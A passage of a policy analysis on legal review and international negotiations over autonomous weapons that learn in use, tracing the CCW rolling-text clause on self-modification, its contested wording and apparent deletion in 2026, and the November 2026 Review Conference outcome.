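The ICRC doubts that probabilities would let a commander anticipate a weapon's effects well enough. Artillery officers also rely on probabilities, but theirs come from firing similar shells, while those for a learning munition may come from a version of its target recogniser that has since changed. The ICRC's case is therefore strongest against munitions that retain what they learn from one sortie to the next and search for targets near civilians.

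The ICRC still regards legal review as essential, and thinks a rigorous review should already lead states to impose many of the limits the ICRC recommends. But it does not think review is enough on its own, because existing law leaves some questions unanswered and states disagree about what the law requires. This is part of its case for new treaty rules.

### What national rules require after a change

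In a 2016 statement that Buchan quotes, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. It did not limit this to changes that people make, so a munition that had learned to recognise a new kind of target would seem to need another review. This commitment would be difficult to apply to a weapon whose capability changes by the hour, and it leaves open who must notice the change.

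Australia comes closer to repeated review. Its April 2024 guide provides for reviews of an autonomous weapon from inception through acquisition and "during its in-service use". Reviewers can also approve a weapon subject to considerations about how troops use it, which could include a limit on how long it may learn before someone resets or tests it. But an in-service review would not necessarily cover what the weapon might learn next.

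The United States has a policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, that is separate from its weapons reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 original. Both versions call for further testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, to check that its safety features still work. A weapon could pass those tests without a lawyer reviewing it again.

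The 2023 directive may soon be updated. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as its latest update. On 5 June, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. No new version seems to have been published since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

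One of the memorandum's stated aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Pentagon published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against a revision of the directive that shortens testing or weakens safeguards. A weapon that learns in use would need more testing, and repeated testing, than the directive was designed for, so it would be among the first to suffer from such a revision.

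## What have governments agreed about weapons that learn?

No treaty has a rule on weapons that learn. Diplomats in Geneva drafted one, argued over its wording for months and seem to have deleted it on the last night of talks in September 2026. They met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. The GGE and the convention's conferences decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a text.

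### Learning in the talks from 2018 to 2021

China's position paper of April 2018 included learning in its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. It listed five basic characteristics, the last of which was "evolution", meaning that the device could learn from its surroundings and "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations". The other four were lethality, no human control at any point after activation, no means of stopping the weapon, and indiscriminate effects.

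If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the definition excludes every weapon with a frozen model, as well as the invented munition if its operator can call it back. Armies have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills at random, so a ban based on this definition would affect almost nothing they want to buy. In 2022, China used much the same list to describe the "unacceptable" weapons it was willing to prohibit.

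The GGE began with general principles, setting out ten in its August 2018 report and adding an eleventh in 2019. Principle (e) of the 2019 list repeats the test in Article 36 almost word for word, but ties it to each state's existing obligations, so it creates no new duty for states outside Additional Protocol I. It also covers only a "new" weapon and leaves open whether a weapon that has changed itself is new. The 2019 report listed self-adaptation as one of several characteristics that states might study further.

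In September 2021 the GGE's Chair wrote in a paper that self-learning "could introduce a risk of unpredictability", but the paper was not an agreed text. The convention's Sixth Review Conference, held that December, only told the GGE to keep working on possible measures.

### The clause on real-time learning

States gave the GGE a more definite task in 2023. Its mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the work and kept revising a single draft, known as the rolling text.

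The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems included a clause under which states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The clause expressly covered changes made through "real-time machine learning".

If an operator told the invented munition to look for armoured vehicles inside a square of ten kilometres for up to four hours, the clause would let the munition learn to fly more efficiently, but not extend the square on its own or add fuel trucks to its target list. Engineers could still retrain the recogniser between missions, because people would be making that change.

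Reviewers worry most about the case in which, after a week of learning, the munition's instructions still specify "armoured vehicles" but its recogniser now classifies some combine harvesters as such. Whether the clause permits this drift is unclear because the rolling text did not define mission parameters. If they are only the instructions the operator enters, they have not changed and the clause permits the drift. If they also include what the machine classifies as an armoured vehicle, the clause forbids the drift, provided the change is significant.

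It is also hard to decide whether a change is significant. Each hourly update might be too small to count as significant, yet a week of them could together lead the munition to attack tractors. As the drone detector showed, a small change in a model can do great damage. "Human intervention" does not have to involve a test, so an operator who accepted 200 updates each morning without examining any would arguably have intervened.

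Another paragraph in the same draft partly made up for this by saying that states should review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. It did not limit this to modifications that people make, so it could have covered a recogniser that had changed itself. If states had followed both paragraphs, a person would have had to approve an important change and a lawyer would have had to review it. Neither paragraph said that reviewers should consider what the weapon might learn next, though legal scholars accept repeated review only on that condition.

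The draft also included a ban on using any autonomous weapon, whether or not it learns, if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This ban depended on the circumstances of use, so it might have allowed the munition that resets before each sortie and hunts tanks in empty desert.

### Arguments over the wording

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that most observers at an online meeting on 28 January 2026 welcomed the draft as a good basis for negotiations, but some objected to the word "significantly". A few pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to say that such changes must lead to new training and technical support. Others complained that the draft had dropped earlier language on predictability and reliability, which was restored by the summer.

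A few participants also noted that the draft said states "should" carry out legal reviews, testing and training. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, made a similar point in March, reminding delegates that Article 36 already obliges its parties to review weapons. The draft said its recommendations were "in addition to" legal obligations, so it did not remove that duty. But a government that neglects its reviews might use the draft as an excuse, because it only recommends them.

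The word "must" is a problem because it could suggest that states outside the Protocol are bound anyway, including military powers such as the United States, Israel and Türkiye. In a debate on 2 September, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, 2026), Ukraine replied that membership is a poor guide to practice, since some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews and some parties have none. It called weapons review an emerging standard that the text could help to develop, and wanted a separate paragraph on modified weapons as a safeguard.

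By then the drafts used "substantial" instead of "significant", and Mexico and Belgium disliked that too. Britain proposed "material", which it said was more familiar in legal reviews. The next day the Chair adopted the word throughout. According to a further United Nations (2026) transcript, he thought "substantially" had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity". The new word matches Buchan's threshold, but it is just as hard to apply to changes that nobody planned.

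The clause also changed during 2026. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), described it as an assurance that only a human can change a system's "target and mission parameters". Adding "target" improved the clause, because it made it harder to argue that the rule didn't cover a drifting recogniser. The clause may no longer have mentioned machine learning explicitly by then, but a rule against any change by the system would still cover learning.

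Israel objected to the condition that a human must execute or authorise each such change. It argued that a lawful update might happen within limits people had set beforehand, with nobody involved at the time (United Nations, 2026, transcript). It proposed forbidding only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL".

Israel's objection was reasonable, because the clause, read strictly, might have stopped the munition from shrinking its search area when it detected a column of refugees, which is the kind of learning Boothby was willing to accept. But Israel's wording would have removed most of the clause's value. Other paragraphs already required lawful use, and a rule that forbids only unlawful changes does not help an operator identify them in advance. A narrower exception, for changes that can only reduce what the weapon attacks, would have met the objection and kept more of the clause's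 value.

### Did the clause survive?

On 4 September, a few hours before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", according to the United Nations transcript. The draft therefore almost certainly still contained a clause about mission parameters. The Chair then suspended the meeting until half past seven and proposed to "stop the clock", a procedure that lets diplomats keep working after a deadline without formally missing it.

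The clause seems to have disappeared that night. The most detailed comparison of the Chair's 5 June draft with the final report, which became public on 14 September, is in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21). It found that the final report had dropped the clause on mission parameters, the review of modified weapons, the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and every mention of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

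Other reporting supports parts of this account. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The investigation found that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, describes about 15 hours of closed-door edits that removed the requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably. The two delegations each brought around ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

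Türkiye's statement and the magazine's comparison can both be true if delegates deleted the clause during those last hours. A weaker sentence about mission parameters could have remained, but the magazine lists the whole provision as dropped.

| Provision | Rolling text, December 2025 | Drafts in the final session | Adopted report, as 한겨레21 describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No "significant" change without human intervention | No "material" change unless a human makes or authorises it | Dropped |
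| Review of modified weapons | States should review changes with a "significant" impact on targeting | The same, with "substantial" and then "material" | Dropped |
| Review of new weapons | States "should" review | States "must" review, according to their own obligations | Not among the reported deletions |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited, over Israeli and American objections | Dropped |
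| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Required, with disputes over the standard | Dropped |

The duty to review new weapons probably stayed, and may have become firmer, since Türkiye listed the paragraph on it among those that said "must". A new definition might also widen the duty. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari points out that the report defines an autonomous weapon by what a combination of components "is capable of" doing. Sensors and software elsewhere in a network might then count as parts of the weapon and need review. If a scout drone learned in use and passed targets to a munition whose own recognition software was fixed, reviewers would have to consider what the drone had learned.

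Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries had agreed to the report, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The case for a treaty

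In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the rolling text. A year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. They argue, among other things, that rules on autonomous weapons must keep applying after someone switches the weapon on. In the September debate, Norway noted that attackers have a duty of constant care, which may require them to reassess an attack as circumstances change. A judgement made before activation might therefore not be enough.

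Pakistan added that a commander could decide in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law and still have no means of constraining it afterwards. "Care is a standard of conduct", its delegate said, whereas capacity is an ability to act. Neither state was speaking specifically about learning, but a weapon that changes in flight is a clear example of what they feared, because a user's correct judgement about it at take-off may no longer hold an hour later.

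Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it urged states to keep the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate, along with the requirements for predictability and realistic testing, and to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. It did not ask for a separate ban on learning in use, though the ban on unforeseeable effects would already cover much of it.

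The ICRC also wanted to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. This rule would usefully limit what the invented munition could learn. It could get better at recognising tanks, but could not learn to attack buses because those at the front often carry soldiers. The limit would still depend on the recogniser identifying tanks correctly.

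### The case against binding rules

States that resist a treaty generally say that existing law is enough. Israel said so directly in September. Russia and the United States have long held similar views, and the United States prefers voluntary commitments. The argument is that IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so special rules would either repeat the law or add restrictions that nobody has shown to be necessary.

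Some of their objections directly concern weapons that learn. According to 한겨레21, Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan agreed that nobody could achieve it, but said predictability was still important. The two positions were closer than they sounded, and Australia, France and Singapore offered a compromise by asking for "adequate" or "sufficient" predictability. That would have left reviewers to decide how much was enough, as they must already do under Article 36.

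Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham responded with definitions. Predictability, for example, would mean reliably anticipating a system's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. A learning weapon could in principle meet that definition if engineers limited how it could change.

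Israel also argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban on unforeseeable effects redundant. Austria was baffled, because the ban had long been in the text, nobody had objected to it, and it restated existing law.

Türkiye's statement suggests one reason someone would spend the last night deleting the ban, even if it only restated existing law. Türkiye insisted that accepting the text did not mean accepting its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. For a state outside Additional Protocol I, even a familiar rule can create a new obligation. Türkiye also wanted assurance that nobody would have to share source code or training data. This matters to reviewers of learning weapons,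 who would need both.

Singapore also raised the practical objection that air defences may have only seconds to react, too little time for a person to step in. This counts against requiring constant human control, which Norway and the ICRC said they were not asking for. It is a weak argument for letting such a system change its own targeting while it operates, since engineers can test a fast system and then freeze it.

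### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the GGE's report. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the fullest account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

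Over the following days, the majority gave up one element after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text no longer included either the phrase or the word.

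The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's content and legal force are undecided. Løvold reports that the original proposal set a deadline of 2028 but does not say whether the final decision kept it.

Løvold calls the outcome a failure, and it was one for anyone who wanted binding rules soon. It does go slightly further than earlier mandates. In 2021 states asked the GGE for possible measures, in 2023 for elements of an instrument, and now for an instrument. But consensus still gives every member a veto, and delegates would have to restore a clause on learning that they seem to have just removed. States could adopt stricter rules by negotiating elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Those rules would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

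### Voluntary commitments

SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. The main such discussions, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), have produced three non-binding texts, and support has fallen. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. China had endorsed the 2023 Hague declaration but abstained in Seoul. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the third text, Pathways to Action, at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 (CIGI gives the year as 2025).

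The Seoul blueprint encourages states to develop effective legal review procedures and mentions rigorous testing and continuous monitoring, but it has no rule for systems that keep learning after deployment. Pathways to Action was meant to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice, and it drew on a September 2025 report by GC REAIM, the summits' expert commission. That report is advice to governments and is not binding either.

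The United States launched a more specific commitment at the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. These states agreed that they should make sure, for example through monitoring, that "critical safety features have not been degraded" in "self-learning or continuously updating" military systems. This commitment is also voluntary, and it is narrower than the lost CCW clause. An army could follow it by checking that the munition still stayed within its map boundary and responded to its recall command, without examining what the recogniser had learned to attack.
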